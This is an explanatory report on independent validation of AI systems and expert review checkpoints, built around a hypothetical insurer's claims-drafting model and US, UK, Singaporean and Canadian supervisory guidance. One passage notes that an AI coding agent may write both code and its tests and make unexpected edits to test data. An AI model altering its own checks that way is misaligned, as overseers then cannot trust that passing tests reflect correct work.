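# Independent validation of AI systems and expert checkpoints in day-to-day operations

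## What independent validation and an expert checkpoint are

Independent validation of an AI system is testing, by people who did not build it, to find out whether the system is fit for its intended use in real conditions. The testers are independent if the builders do not control their pay, reporting line or methods. An expert checkpoint is a point in a workflow where a single AI output waits until a qualified person approves, changes or rejects it. An organisation that uses AI to handle loans, insurance claims or customer complaints has to decide who besides the builders tests the system and which outputs need an expert's approval before they take effect.

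Validation by outsiders predates its use on AI. By 1993, when the National Research Council published *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes*, two contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, were checking Shuttle flight software that other companies had written. IBM, one of those companies, also had a checking team separate from its programmers. IEEE, the engineers' professional body, first published its standard for such work, IEEE 1012, in 1986. The current edition (IEEE, 2025), published in August 2025, covers hardware and whole systems as well as software. US bank supervisors apply a similar discipline to the statistical models banks use to estimate risk. Their current guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), replaced guidance from 2011.

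### Builders, deployers and an invented insurer

The builder of an AI system is the team that designs, trains, configures or integrates it, in-house or at a vendor. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work. A company that buys a model can easily be both, because the model is of little use until someone writes its instructions and connects it to the company's data.

A hypothetical insurer sells home and motor policies. It licenses a large language model from a vendor, and its own digital team has written the model's instructions and linked it to the policy wordings and claims files. The system answers customers' questions in a chat window and drafts 10,000 claim decisions a month (pay, pay in part, or refuse), each with a letter giving the reasons.

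The vendor and the digital team are the builders, and the insurer is the deployer. The digital team answers to the head of technology. The validators work in the risk department and answer to the chief risk officer. They test the system before release and again every quarter, and none of them wrote any part of it. The claims experts are experienced handlers in the claims department who settled claims by hand before the insurer adopted the system. They now review the letters it drafts before they go out. Their head of department also answers for how fast the company settles claims, a pressure the validators do not share.

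The parts of an AI system that come from a vendor are the hardest to validate. The Federal Reserve warns banks that a vendor may not share the code, data or methodology they would have for a model of their own. It still treats validating the product, whether internally or externally, as an important part of managing the risk.

### Judging a system and judging an output

Verification tests whether a system meets its specification, and validation tests whether it is fit for use. NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), which takes its definitions from IEEE 1012, links verification with building the software correctly and validation with solving the right problem. Suppose the insurer's specification requires the system to refuse every claim reported more than thirty days after the damage. The system does this every time, so it passes verification. But the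 policy includes an exception for customers who were in hospital, which the digital team left out of the specification. Finding this fault requires a test based on the policy wording.

The National Research Council observed that software engineers often combine verification and validation, so the usual abbreviation is IV&V, for independent verification and validation. NASA has its analysts ask three questions throughout: whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it should not, and whether it will respond as expected under adverse conditions. For the insurer, the questions are whether the drafts are right, whether the chat assistant ever promises cover that the customer does not have, and what happens when a claim file is incomplete or a customer is trying to mislead.

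Independent validation happens before release and at intervals afterwards. The Federal Reserve describes validation before first use as the general practice, but allows that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model earlier, in which case it should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. Monitoring continues because products, clients and markets change even when the model does not. The validator's report is only advisory unless there is a release gate, a technical or procedural step that blocks the system from going live until a named validator approves it.

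An expert checkpoint is part of daily operations. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe an assistant at an Indian insurer that is similar to the invented one. A claims officer asks it whether a policy covers water damage from a burst geyser, reads the generated answer and writes "not covered" on the file. The answer is then part of a record on which somebody's claim depends, so a checkpoint is useful only if it comes before the officer writes on the file. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, asks organisations to place such checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and treats testing before deployment as a separate task.

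Independent validation and expert checkpoints can find different faults. Validators who run 2,000 old claims through the system may discover that it refuses storm damage claims twice as often as the handlers did. An expert who reads one refusal at a time may find each one arguable and miss the pattern. But the expert can stop a wrong letter before it goes out this afternoon, which a quarterly test can't do.

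### Three kinds of independence

Developers cannot be completely objective about their own work. NASA's *IV&V Surveillance*, a page in the agency's software handbook, says the same of a developer's in-house testers, because the product is still in a sense "theirs". Engineers in the IEEE 1012 tradition therefore assess the checking team's independence from the builders in three respects, and a team can be independent in one respect but not in another.

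Technical independence means that the validators took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. They lose some of that independence when they use the developers' tools or data. The National Research Council accepted that validators often have to share simulators or compilers with developers, but wanted extra tests of anything shared, because a common tool can mask the errors that the validators are looking for. If the insurer's validators test the system on the digital team's collection of sample claims, their test will also omit any type of claim that the digital team forgot.

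Managerial independence means that the validators belong to a different organisation from the builders and the programme's managers, and decide for themselves what to test, how and when. NASA adds that validators must be able to report their findings to management without needing the developers' approval. The Shuttle programme compromised on this independence. Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology reported to NASA at the same level as the firms whose code they checked. Intermetrics concentrated on ascent and descent, and looked at other parts of the software only after the programme had called them urgent.

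Financial independence means that somebody other than the builders controls the validators' budget. The safety office at the Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director. But the Shuttle Program Office provided part of the money for its checking, and the National Research Council concluded that the safety office was not financially independent of it. The validators need not control the budget themselves. NASA's standard requires only that they have enough funding to finish the work and that nobody uses that funding to pressure them.

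The National Research Council described four arrangements then in use, which keep these kinds of independence to different degrees. The last column gives the insurer's equivalent of each.

| Arrangement | Where the checking team sits | Independence that remains | At the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Outside the developer, reporting to a part of the customer's organisation with no hand in development | Technical, managerial and financial | The risk department testing the vendor's model |
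| Modified | In a separate company, with direction and money from the same managers as the developers | Some technical and managerial | A testing firm that the head of technology hires |
| Internal | In the developer's own company, under different managers | Some technical and managerial | The risk department testing the digital team's work |
| Embedded | Beside the developers, under the same managers | Strictly none | A tester on the digital team |

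The risk department appears twice because its independence depends on whose work it is testing. It has no stake in the vendor's reputation, but it shares an employer, a culture and a profit target with the digital team. An internal team does have an advantage over an outside one, since it already knows the system and is therefore cheaper and quicker to start.

The embedded team in the table consists of the developer's own staff. In the debate about AI, however, an embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator (a validator from another organisation) who works inside the developer with access close to an employee's.

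A validator needs more than independence to be useful. Bank supervisors use the term "effective challenge", which the Federal Reserve defines as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risk and bring about changes. It says these experts need the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing in the organisation to get changes made. At the insurer, a statistician who has never read a policy wording lacks the expertise, and a validator whose bonus depends on the launch date lacks the independence. Standing is the easiest condition to overlook. A team can be expert and entirely separate, send its report to the head of technology, and still see the system go live unaltered. The definition also works well outside banking, though the guidance itself does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps on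 their own.

### A person in, on or over the loop

Writers on human oversight of AI describe a person's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in information and acts on it. In Darapaneni and colleagues' scheme, a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions, and a person over the loop sets the system's objectives and reviews aggregate results.

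At the insurer, a claims expert in the loop reads a draft before the letter goes out. Reading all 10,000 drafts at six minutes each takes 1,000 hours a month, and under that load the experts risk approving drafts without properly checking them. An expert on the loop lets the letters go out and watches a queue of unusual cases, but attention can fade or there can be too many alerts to follow. The managers over the loop set a ceiling on automatic payments and study the monthly figures, where harm to an individual customer will show up late, if at all. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend combining the three roles according to the stakes, with case-by-case approval above a certain value or for vulnerable people.

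The terms are less settled than this suggests. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced "in the loop" to the control engineering of the 1950s, where designers of missile fire control treated the operator as a component whose task should ideally be no more complex than a simple amplifier's. They counted about ten later meanings, the broadest of which is any human involvement at all. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's data protection authority (PDPC) uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" as synonyms. The European Commission's guidelines on trustworthy AI add "in command" to "in" and "on", for a person who oversees the system's activity as a whole and decides when to use it.

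A vendor's assurance that there is a "human in the loop" is of little use by itself. Under PDPC's definition, the useful test is whether the decision can go ahead without an affirmative act by a person. An expert checkpoint passes that test for the outputs it holds, and it need not hold all of them. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement for AI agents, from a person who approves every action to one who only observes. One intermediate level requires approval only at critical steps, such as a payment above a set amount.

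### Measuring a check

Suppose 500 of the insurer's 10,000 monthly drafts are wrong. If the experts detect 400 of them, their catch rate (the share of wrong outputs a reviewer detects) is 80 per cent. If they also wrongly change or reject 95 of the 9,500 correct drafts, their false overturn rate is 1 per cent. Both rates matter because a reviewer who rejected every draft would have a perfect catch rate.

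The same measures apply to an automated checker, which is software, often another AI model, that tests an output before it takes effect. If a checker placed before the experts passes 100 of the 500 wrong drafts, and the experts then let 40 of those through, the 40 are joint misses, errors that both checks failed to detect. The number of joint misses depends on how well the experts catch the errors the software missed, which their average performance may not predict well. Experts may also be affected by automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite conflicting evidence. An expert who sees the AI's draft first, perhaps with a checker's approval attached, may judge the claim less carefully than one who starts from the file.

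### Five positions and three questions

Advocates of separate validators want people inside the organisation, but outside the building team, to decide whether a system goes live. Others would leave validation to the builders, who know the system best and can repair a fault as soon as they find it. Supporters of outside evaluators argue that anyone on the company's payroll shares its interest in a launch, so another organisation should make the judgement. A fourth group favours expert checkpoints, because no test before release can cover every case and a qualified person can still stop a bad decision before it reaches a customer. A fifth group would replace most expert review with automated checks, which can examine all 10,000 drafts without fatigue.

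Three questions divide them. Do independent validators find faults that builders miss? Do experts catch the AI's errors when the draft is plausible and the queue is long? And which decisions do enough harm when they go wrong to justify a check?

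## The case for validators separate from the builders

A team that tests its own work is likely to repeat in the test the mistakes it made while building. The fullest official argument for separate validators is *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks. The agencies accepted that a model's developer is an important source of information about it, but not an objective one. They wanted validators who had no responsibility for developing or using the model and no stake in whether it passed.

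NIST, the US standards agency, applies the idea to all kinds of AI systems. The *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its voluntary framework for managing AI risk, calls for regular assessments by internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system, by independent assessors, or by both. NIST says independent review can make testing more effective and reduce internal bias and conflicts of interest. This is a low bar, since a close colleague of the developers would meet it if they had not worked on the system. *Measure*, a chapter of the playbook that accompanies the framework, goes further by suggesting separate testing teams and a check on whether testers have enough independence, standing and resources. NIST is revising the framework and will update the playbook afterwards.

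The supervisors and NIST base their case for separate validators on four main reasons a builder's own test might fail: shared assumptions, overuse of one set of test cases, incentives and deadlines. Neither offers figures for how many more faults separate validators find.

### Shared assumptions

Suppose the insurer's policies deduct an excess of £250 for each event. The digital team assumed that one claim form means one event, so when a storm damages a customer's roof and fence and she reports them on two forms, the system deducts the excess twice. The team wrote the answer key for its test cases on the same assumption, so the test marks the double deduction as correct. Running 5,000 cases instead of 500 wouldn't expose the error. A validator who starts from the policy wording, or from claims that handlers settled by hand, will see that the excess applies only once.

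A second check adds less the more often it misses the same errors as the first. If two checks each miss 20 per cent of 500 wrong drafts, the first misses 100. If the second check's failures are independent of the first's, it misses 20 of those 100, so 4 per cent of the wrong drafts get past both checks. If it misses 60 of the 100, 12 per cent get past both.

In both cases the second check misses 100 of the 500 wrong drafts. In the second case, those 100 consist of 60 that the first check also missed and 40 that it caught. An organisation that measures each check separately will find a miss rate of 20 per cent for each, and will not know whether 20 or 60 wrong drafts get past both.

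Technical independence is meant to reduce that overlap. Validators who use the digital team's answer key will miss every double deduction, but those who deliberately check what the builders did not can do better than the 4 per cent. The 2011 guidance called for validators to compare a model with alternative theories and to benchmark its results against other models or outside data, with a warning that a close match could give a bank false comfort.

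### One test set, used too often

Builders usually test several versions of a system, changing the instructions or how it searches the policy documents, and keep whichever scores best. If they use the same cases each time, the best score will be too high even if nobody has done anything wrong.

Suppose the digital team tries 20 variants on the same 500 claims, and every variant has a true accuracy of 90 per cent. Each score will vary by chance, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500), or 1.34 percentage points. If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors, or 2.5 points, above the true figure. The team can therefore expect its best variant to score near 92.5 per cent by chance. If it relied on that score, it would expect 750 wrong drafts in a month of 10,000, when the true accuracy implies 1,000.

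Real variants share a vendor's model and most of their instructions, so they tend to get the same claims wrong and their scores are correlated. An easy set of claims will raise all 20 scores together. A variant stands out only through its differences from the others, and these shrink as the variants become more alike. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *r*, the expected gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − *r*). With a correlation of 0.75, it halves to about 1.25 points.

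However, developers usually read the cases that failed and rewrite the instructions to fix them. After a few rounds, the instructions contain fixes for these particular 500 claims, and some of those fixes will do nothing for the next 500. The calculation above doesn't include the resulting rise in the score.

The remedy is to test on cases that the builders have never seen. On 500 fresh claims, the winning variant's expected score is 90 per cent again. Bank supervisors made a similar distinction in 2011. They said that testing a model on data its developers had held back was part of development and could not replace back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual outcomes from a period that the developers did not use.

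Validators can make their own test cases less reliable in the same way. If the risk department sends back every claim that the system got wrong, the digital team will fix how the system handles those claims, and the next score will be inflated. It is better to describe the type of fault with a few examples, retire those examples and add new claims every quarter.

### Incentives and deadlines

Bank supervisors doubted that people with a stake in the result would be strict enough to set aside test cases and never look at them, though a builder could do so. In 2011, they wrote that effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence, and that people had a stronger incentive to challenge a model when they were further from its development. They suggested that banks also tie validators' pay to the quality of their validations. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim,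 Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) presents an assessment designed for people outside the team that builds and deploys a system, also to minimise conflicts of interest.

Incentives matter more when the output is text, because much of the scoring is a matter of judgement. For example, a refusal letter may give the right decision but only half the reason for it. A tester whose bonus depends on the launch has a motive to mark such a letter correct, and may do so honestly. If 15 of 500 letters are arguable in this way, marking them all correct rather than wrong raises the score by 3 percentage points, which is more than the digital team gained by luck from its 20 variants.

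The supervisors were also sceptical of relying on a system's everyday users to catch its errors. Users tend to question the parts of a model that affect their own results, and are less likely to question an error in their favour. If an insurer's system refuses too many claims, for example, the claims department still meets its target for speed and the finance department sees lower costs. Customers have the most reason to object, but many will assume that the refusal is correct. Validators therefore have to look for errors that make the company money.

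Deadlines weaken testing even when everyone's motives are good. Suppose the digital team plans eight weeks of building and four of testing before a launch date that the insurer has already announced. Building takes eleven weeks, which leaves the same people one week to find and fix faults, and every fault they find threatens the date. Moving the testers to another department does not solve this by itself, because they would still receive the system a week before launch. They also need the power to delay the launch. For urgent cases, the 2011 guidance let control staff grant temporary exceptions to normal validation, subject to limits on the model's use and a timetable for finishing the validation.

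### Building separation into the organisation

The arrangements below follow the supervisors' guidance where it is specific, and the insurer fills in the rest.

The insurer begins with an inventory, because it cannot validate systems it does not know about. The Federal Reserve and OCC asked banks to list models in use, in development and recently retired, with each model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, and the dates of past and planned validations. NIST's framework also includes an inventory of AI systems. The insurer lists the claims drafter and the chat assistant separately but notes that both run on the same vendor's model, so a fault in that model could affect both. While compiling the inventory, the insurer also discovers that a manager in motor claims has been pasting customers' statements into a summarising service that neither the digital team nor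 the risk department had heard of.

The validators then rank the systems by materiality. In the Federal Reserve's current guidance, materiality combines a model's purpose with its exposure, meaning how much its output matters to business decisions. An immaterial model may need only to be listed in the inventory and given some monitoring. The insurer ranks the claims drafter first, because it affects 10,000 decisions a month, and the chat assistant second, because customers may rely on its answers about their cover. A tool that summarizes the minutes of internal meetings ranks last.

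The insurer's validators already report to the chief risk officer. Under the 2011 guidance, the person validators report to should have enough stature to get faults fixed promptly, and the chief risk officer sits on the executive committee with the head of technology.

The insurer builds its release gate into its deployment software, and each approval covers one exact combination of vendor model, instructions and linked documents. If the digital team edits even one sentence of the instructions after approval, the gate blocks the release. Otherwise customers could end up using a different system from the one the validators approved.

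Validators can approve a system for use, block it or approve it with limits. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank should not use a model with significant deficiencies until it had resolved them, except under very tight constraints, and should reject a model whose deficiencies were too severe to fix. The insurer's validators find that the drafter handles motor claims well but deducts the excess twice on some storm claims, so they approve it for motor insurance and block it for home insurance. The head of technology can appeal to the chief executive, who may grant an exception, but only in writing, for thirty days and with a cap on the number of letters.

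Every finding goes into a log with its severity, an owner and a date for the repair. The log also helps show whether the validators have influence. The supervisors thought that a validation team could demonstrate its influence with a record of cases in which validation led the bank to change a model or how it used one. If the insurer's log showed forty findings and no changes, that would suggest its validators have no influence.

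Approval does not last indefinitely. The 2011 guidance called for a review of each model at least once a year, and for validation of any material change. It also asked banks to study overrides, the cases in which a user ignores or alters the model's output, because a high rate of them often means that the model needs revision. The insurer's validators reopen an approval when any of these things happens:

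- the vendor updates or replaces the underlying model;
- the digital team changes the instructions or the linked documents;
- the insurer rewrites a policy or adds a product;
- the system gains a new power, such as sending letters without review;
- claims experts change more than an agreed share of drafts for one type of claim;
- twelve months pass.

The amount of retesting depends on what triggered it. A short rerun of standard cases is enough after correcting a spelling mistake, but a new vendor model requires repeating the whole validation.

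Internal audit checks the process without repeating the validation. The 2011 guidance added that auditors who had done some of the validation should not assess the overall arrangements. The insurer's auditors compare each of ten versions that went live in the past year with its approval. They also look for systems missing from the inventory and check whether any validator's bonus depends on a launch.

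### What a clean test proves

After the digital team fixes the problem with the excess, the validators test the system on 300 past claims that the builders have never seen, drawn at random from every type of policy. The validators find no errors, but this does not prove that the system is free of faults.

If 1 draft in 100 were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9 per cent. With a higher error rate, a clean result would be even less likely. So zero errors in 300 cases gives an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the true error rate, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this bound. At 10,000 drafts a month, the clean test is consistent with up to about 100 wrong letters a month.

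The result is still useful because it all but rules out an error rate of 5 per cent, at which the validators would have expected to find about 15 errors. They would need 3,000 cases without an error to lower the upper bound on the error rate to 0.1 per cent. If a late delivery had left them time for only 100, the bound would have been about 3 per cent. That increase is one way to measure how much a late delivery weakens the test.

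The bound for any one type of claim is much weaker. If 15 of the 300 were storm claims, finding no errors in those 15 is compatible with an error rate of up to 18 per cent, and the fault was in storm claims. The validators should therefore sample extra storm claims and report them separately. The calculation also assumes that next year's claims will resemble last year's and that the people scoring the drafts notice every error. If they notice only 80 per cent, the overall bound rises from 1 per cent to about 1.25 per cent.

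### What US bank supervisors now ask

The 2011 guidance was never a regulation, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, examiners long treated it as if it had the force of law. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 all three agencies replaced it with a shorter text. The new version is less specific about how banks should do the work, according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the two by the law firm Orrick.

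| | 2011 guidance | April 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, sufficient independence, and the standing to bring about change |
| Separation | Validators with no stake in the result, with detail on reporting lines and pay | Clear roles, and attention to conflicts of interest between developers and validators |
| Restricting use | Explicit authority for control staff | Limits or closer monitoring when a bank uses a model before validation is complete |
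| Repeat validation | Review at least once a year, and validation of material changes | Timing that varies with the model, its purpose and how it changes |
| Banks most concerned | Those with $1 billion or more in assets, by Orrick's account | Those with more than $30 billion |
| Generative and agentic AI | No mention | Outside the scope |

Much of the substance survives, and validation still covers a model's conceptual soundness, its performance against real outcomes and continuing monitoring. The agencies still describe inventories as common practice and expect internal audit to judge whether a bank's methods are rigorous. But the Federal Reserve now says that a bank will face no supervisory criticism for failing to comply with the guidance. The agencies can act only on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices resulting from poor management of model risk.

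Opponents of separate teams can also quote the new text, which says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review "rather than on organizational structure". The 2011 guidance had already said that independence was not an end in itself and that banks should judge it by actions and outcomes, so the principle has changed less than Orrick suggests when it reads the new sentence as a notable shift away from independence. The new text does omit most of the earlier detail about whom validators report to, how the bank pays them and what they can stop.

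The sentence is right about testing, but rigour alone does not remove two of the four mechanisms, incentives and deadlines. This is presumably why the 2026 guidance keeps independence and standing in its definition of effective challenge.

For a system like the insurer's, the exclusion of generative and agentic AI matters more than any change of wording. The agencies let banks choose controls for these systems through their ordinary risk management. The 2011 text would also have fit them poorly because it defined a model by its quantitative output, although it did ask for rigorous control of more qualitative methods. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, has since called for assessing whether the existing AI guidance is "fit for the future", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026).

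In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the April guidance, the OCC promised a joint request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". Two months later, a Reuters report on Channel NewsAsia, *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, still described the request as planned, and it does not seem to have appeared by late November. The FDIC published its own request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but that request is about the examination of banks' information technology and mentions agentic AI as one of several emerging technologies.

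The OCC also acted on its own, issuing *Super Intelligence* (2026) on 4 November, a framework for its examiners that takes its title from the US government's new term for AI. The law firm Steptoe, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. But the OCC recognises in the framework that validating a system once may not be enough if its behaviour changes with model updates, new prompts or a vendor's modifications. The insurer's first two triggers for revalidation cover those changes.

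Examiners may rank AI uses in four illustrative tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest tier and customer communications that an AI agent initiates in the second. Examiners may also look for independent review, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. A US bank that uses generative AI may therefore have to answer questions about independent review, although no current guidance calls for it.

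### Britain, Singapore and Canada

Other supervisors have kept more emphasis on independence or covered AI more explicitly. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's five principles on model risk, in force since May 2024, include independent validation, but they apply only to banks permitted to calculate capital requirements with their own models. In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines for all financial institutions that cover generative AI and AI agents. Institutions would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess how material each one is.

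Canada's financial supervisor published its revised Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and it takes effect in May 2027. The guideline counts AI and machine-learning methods as models and applies to federally regulated insurers as well as banks, so if the invented insurer were Canadian, it would have to apply the guideline to its claims drafter.

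## The case for keeping validation with the builders

People who would leave validation with the builders accept that a team can repeat its own mistakes in its tests, but they object to the usual remedy, a second team that sees the system less often and understands it less well. They can also cite US bank supervisors, whose 2026 guidance treats the rigour of a validation as more important than organisational structure. Most of their evidence comes from commercial software.

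### What the builders know

The insurer's digital team knows things about the claims drafter that aren't written down. The team remembers that the drafter made mistakes when a claim file contained two dates of loss, and that the instruction that fixed this made it worse at handling theft claims. Validators who start from the specification and the policy wording may not test for either problem.

hamel.dev's *Q*, a practitioner's answer to whether a company should outsource the labelling of its AI system's outputs, calls handing over the analysis of errors "usually a big mistake". A scoring guide can't hold everything an expert knows, and a company that sends the reading elsewhere often loses the link between seeing a failure and working out how to improve the product.

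*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how inside knowledge can correct a test result. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42 per cent on the CORE-Bench benchmark. An Anthropic researcher found that the grader rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991…, that some tasks were ambiguous and that others were impossible to reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and ran the model in less restrictive software, it scored 95 per cent. An outsider who reported the first score would have badly underestimated the model. But developers have much more reason to look for faults in a test when their model scores low than when it scores high.

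O'Reilly's *6 Test Management* gives the standard reply that people tend to be blind to their own errors. The builders may also lack the knowledge that matters most. hamel.dev recommends giving a subject expert the final say on quality, and warns that general developers and IT staff often label outputs superficially or wrongly. At the insurer, that expert is a claims handler. Anthropic similarly recommends that the people closest to the product's requirements and users define success, and encourages sales staff to contribute test cases.

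### Daily changes and quarterly reviews

If the digital team edits the drafter's instructions every working day, by the end of a quarter the validators' last full test was of a version about sixty edits old. The insurer's release gate prevents this only by making edits wait for approval. Even if a short retest takes only three days, the validators can clear just twenty versions a quarter, so the digital team will put three edits into each. When a version fails, nobody knows at first which edit was responsible.

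Large financial firms make far more changes than that. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a UK regulator, analysed more than a million changes to live systems in 2019. King's *Major tech changes more likely to cause incidents* reports that the average firm in the sample made 35,000 that year, or about 140 every working day. Some firms used advisory boards to approve changes. HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021) reports that these boards approved over 90 per cent of the major changes the FCA reviewed, and that in some firms the board had not rejected any.

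DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, reports in *Streamlining change approval* that its 2019 research found no evidence that more formal, external reviews were associated with fewer failed changes. The data did support the idea that heavy approval slows delivery, which leads firms to release larger batches with a higher risk of failure. The book *Accelerate*, quoted in Octopus' *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, also found no correlation between external approval and the rate of failed changes in surveys from 2014 to 2017.

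These findings count against approval boards more than against validators, because a manager reads a description of a change while a validator runs 300 claims through it. In some studies, though, independent testing was not worthwhile either. The findings are also correlations. Octopus notes that some firms set up a board after a series of failed releases, so fragile systems may be the reason for the board. Approval rates may be high partly because teams hold back changes they expect the board to reject. One result in the FCA's review also favours formal control. According to Regulation Tomorrow, firms with longer-established governance had higher success rates.

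The critics of boards still want some changes to get more scrutiny than others. DORA recommends flagging high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny. In the FCA's sample, major changes were twice as likely as standard ones to cause an incident.

### The checks that replace prior review

Builders who validate their own work rely on several practices. The first is to write the tests before the system. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, each clear enough that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The digital team might write down the correct payment for 40 storm claims before it works on the drafter's instructions, so that it can't adjust its answers to match what the drafter produces. Those answers can still be wrong if the team misreads the policy, as it did with the excess.

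Builders can also lock the test data away from whoever writes the system. This has become more important because an AI coding agent may write both a program and its tests. Fowler (2026), in *Recent Changes*, summarises a proposal by Matteo Vaccari to keep the customer's requirements in test data, where they are easier to protect from an agent's unexpected edits. Developers may still trust a passing test too much. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own employer. The developers found agent-written code hard to review, and one of their shortcuts was to treat test results as a guarantee that the code was correct.

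In peer review, a colleague approves each change before it is merged into the shared code. DORA considers this enough to satisfy rules that forbid one person from controlling a process from end to end.

The remaining practices take effect after release. In a staged release, the builders give a new version to a small share of users first and widen its use if nothing goes wrong. They monitor the live system and restore the previous version if a fault appears. Small releases make this easier, and the FCA found that firms with smaller and more frequent releases had higher success rates, according to a passage quoted on sysdesign-wiki. Anthropic says monitoring catches problems that artificial tests miss, but also that it is reactive, so problems reach users before the builders know about them, and that there is often no correct answer to grade against.

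Those drawbacks are serious for the insurer. Suppose the digital team uses a new version for 5 per cent of drafts for one week. That is about 115 drafts, of which perhaps 6 concern storm damage. The drafter deducts the excess twice only if a customer reports one storm on two forms, which may not happen that week. If it does, the customer receives £250 too little and may never notice, so the monitoring will show nothing unusual. The team can restore the old version in minutes, but it can't recall the letters, so someone has to find the affected customers and reopen their claims.

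A staged release is a good substitute for prior review when faults show up quickly and the company can undo them, as when a web page fails to load. It may be a poor substitute when the fault is a wrongly refused claim, which may take a long time to come to light and may be impossible to undo.

### Who feels responsible

A separate test team can make the builders less careful. Hendrickson (2000), in *Better Testing, Worse Quality?*, tells the story of Chuck, a test manager who quadrupled his team. His testers found more bugs in one release than in the previous two combined, yet customers complained more than before. The developers had assumed the testers would catch everything and had cut back on testing their own work. The story is an illustration, but Hendrickson, a software quality consultant, writes that she has seen several real examples. TechBeacon's *Two years no testers what I learned*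 describes the same experience and says that developers with dedicated testers had at some point stopped caring whether their code worked.

Suppose a new version of the claims drafter has 100 faults, and the validators catch 70 per cent of whatever reaches them.

| | Found by builders | Found by validators | Left at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| No validators | 80 | – | 20 |
| Validators, builders as careful as before | 80 | 14 | 6 |
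| Validators, builders less careful | 50 | 35 | 15 |

When the builders relax, two and a half times as many faults get through, although the validators' results look much better. Even so, only 15 faults get through, compared with 20 if there were no validators. The builders' catch rate would have to fall below a third before the insurer was worse off than without validators, unless the extra faults overwhelmed the validators and lowered their catch rate too. Hendrickson advises managers to investigate whenever testers find more and more bugs, since there may be more bugs to find.

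She does not recommend abolishing the test team. When one development lead asks for more testers on his project, Chuck refuses, and the lead then tells his own staff to test everything thoroughly before they hand it over. The insurer's validators could get a similar effect by sending back any version that fails a short list of basic checks, without testing it further.

### Two people and 931 changes

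Many small organisations can't afford two expert teams. *Q* (2025), another answer from hamel.dev, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint a single expert to judge quality, such as a lawyer for a system that analyses legal documents. ACCU's *Non-Superfluous People*, an opinion piece, argues that most projects with more than one or two developers need testers, but accepts that a testing team may be one person.

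Accidentally in Code's *What validation looks like in a two-person software factory* (2026) describes an extreme case. In a "software factory", AI agents do most of the programming while people design the checks. One of the two people running this factory writes that they spend more on running automated checks than on AI. Each time an agent fixes a bug, it must undo the fix, show that a named test then fails, and restore the fix. Dozens of other rules were prompted by a bug or a near miss. People still approve database changes and accept visual changes before a release. After each release, one of them signs in and clicks through the product.

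In April 2026 the factory merged 31 changes into its main code, and in November it merged 931. Urgent fixes to the live product did not rise in proportion. There was one in July, eight in August, one in September and four each in October and November. The product launched in August, and seven of that month's eight fixes repaired defects. In November only one of the four did, and the other three were urgent business changes.

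This is good evidence that two people can run a demanding set of checks at that pace, but much weaker evidence about quality. The count of urgent fixes includes only faults that somebody noticed and thought couldn't wait, while less urgent repairs are among the 931 ordinary changes. The counts from before August are of little use because the product had not yet launched. There is no comparable team with a separate validator, and people whose software factory had failed would be less likely to write about it. Dex Horthy, the chief executive of HumanLayer, argues that such factories can't work at scale whatever checks surround the agents, according to PostHog's *Can software factories actually work?*.

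A small team's product can also affect many people. If a five-person company sold a claims drafter to twenty insurers, its size would explain why it had no validators, but the insurers would still need someone to test the drafter.

### When peers can't keep up

Peer review is the one builder-run practice that always involves a second person, and it takes time that AI-assisted builders may no longer have. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer within a year. Active developers submitted an average of 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

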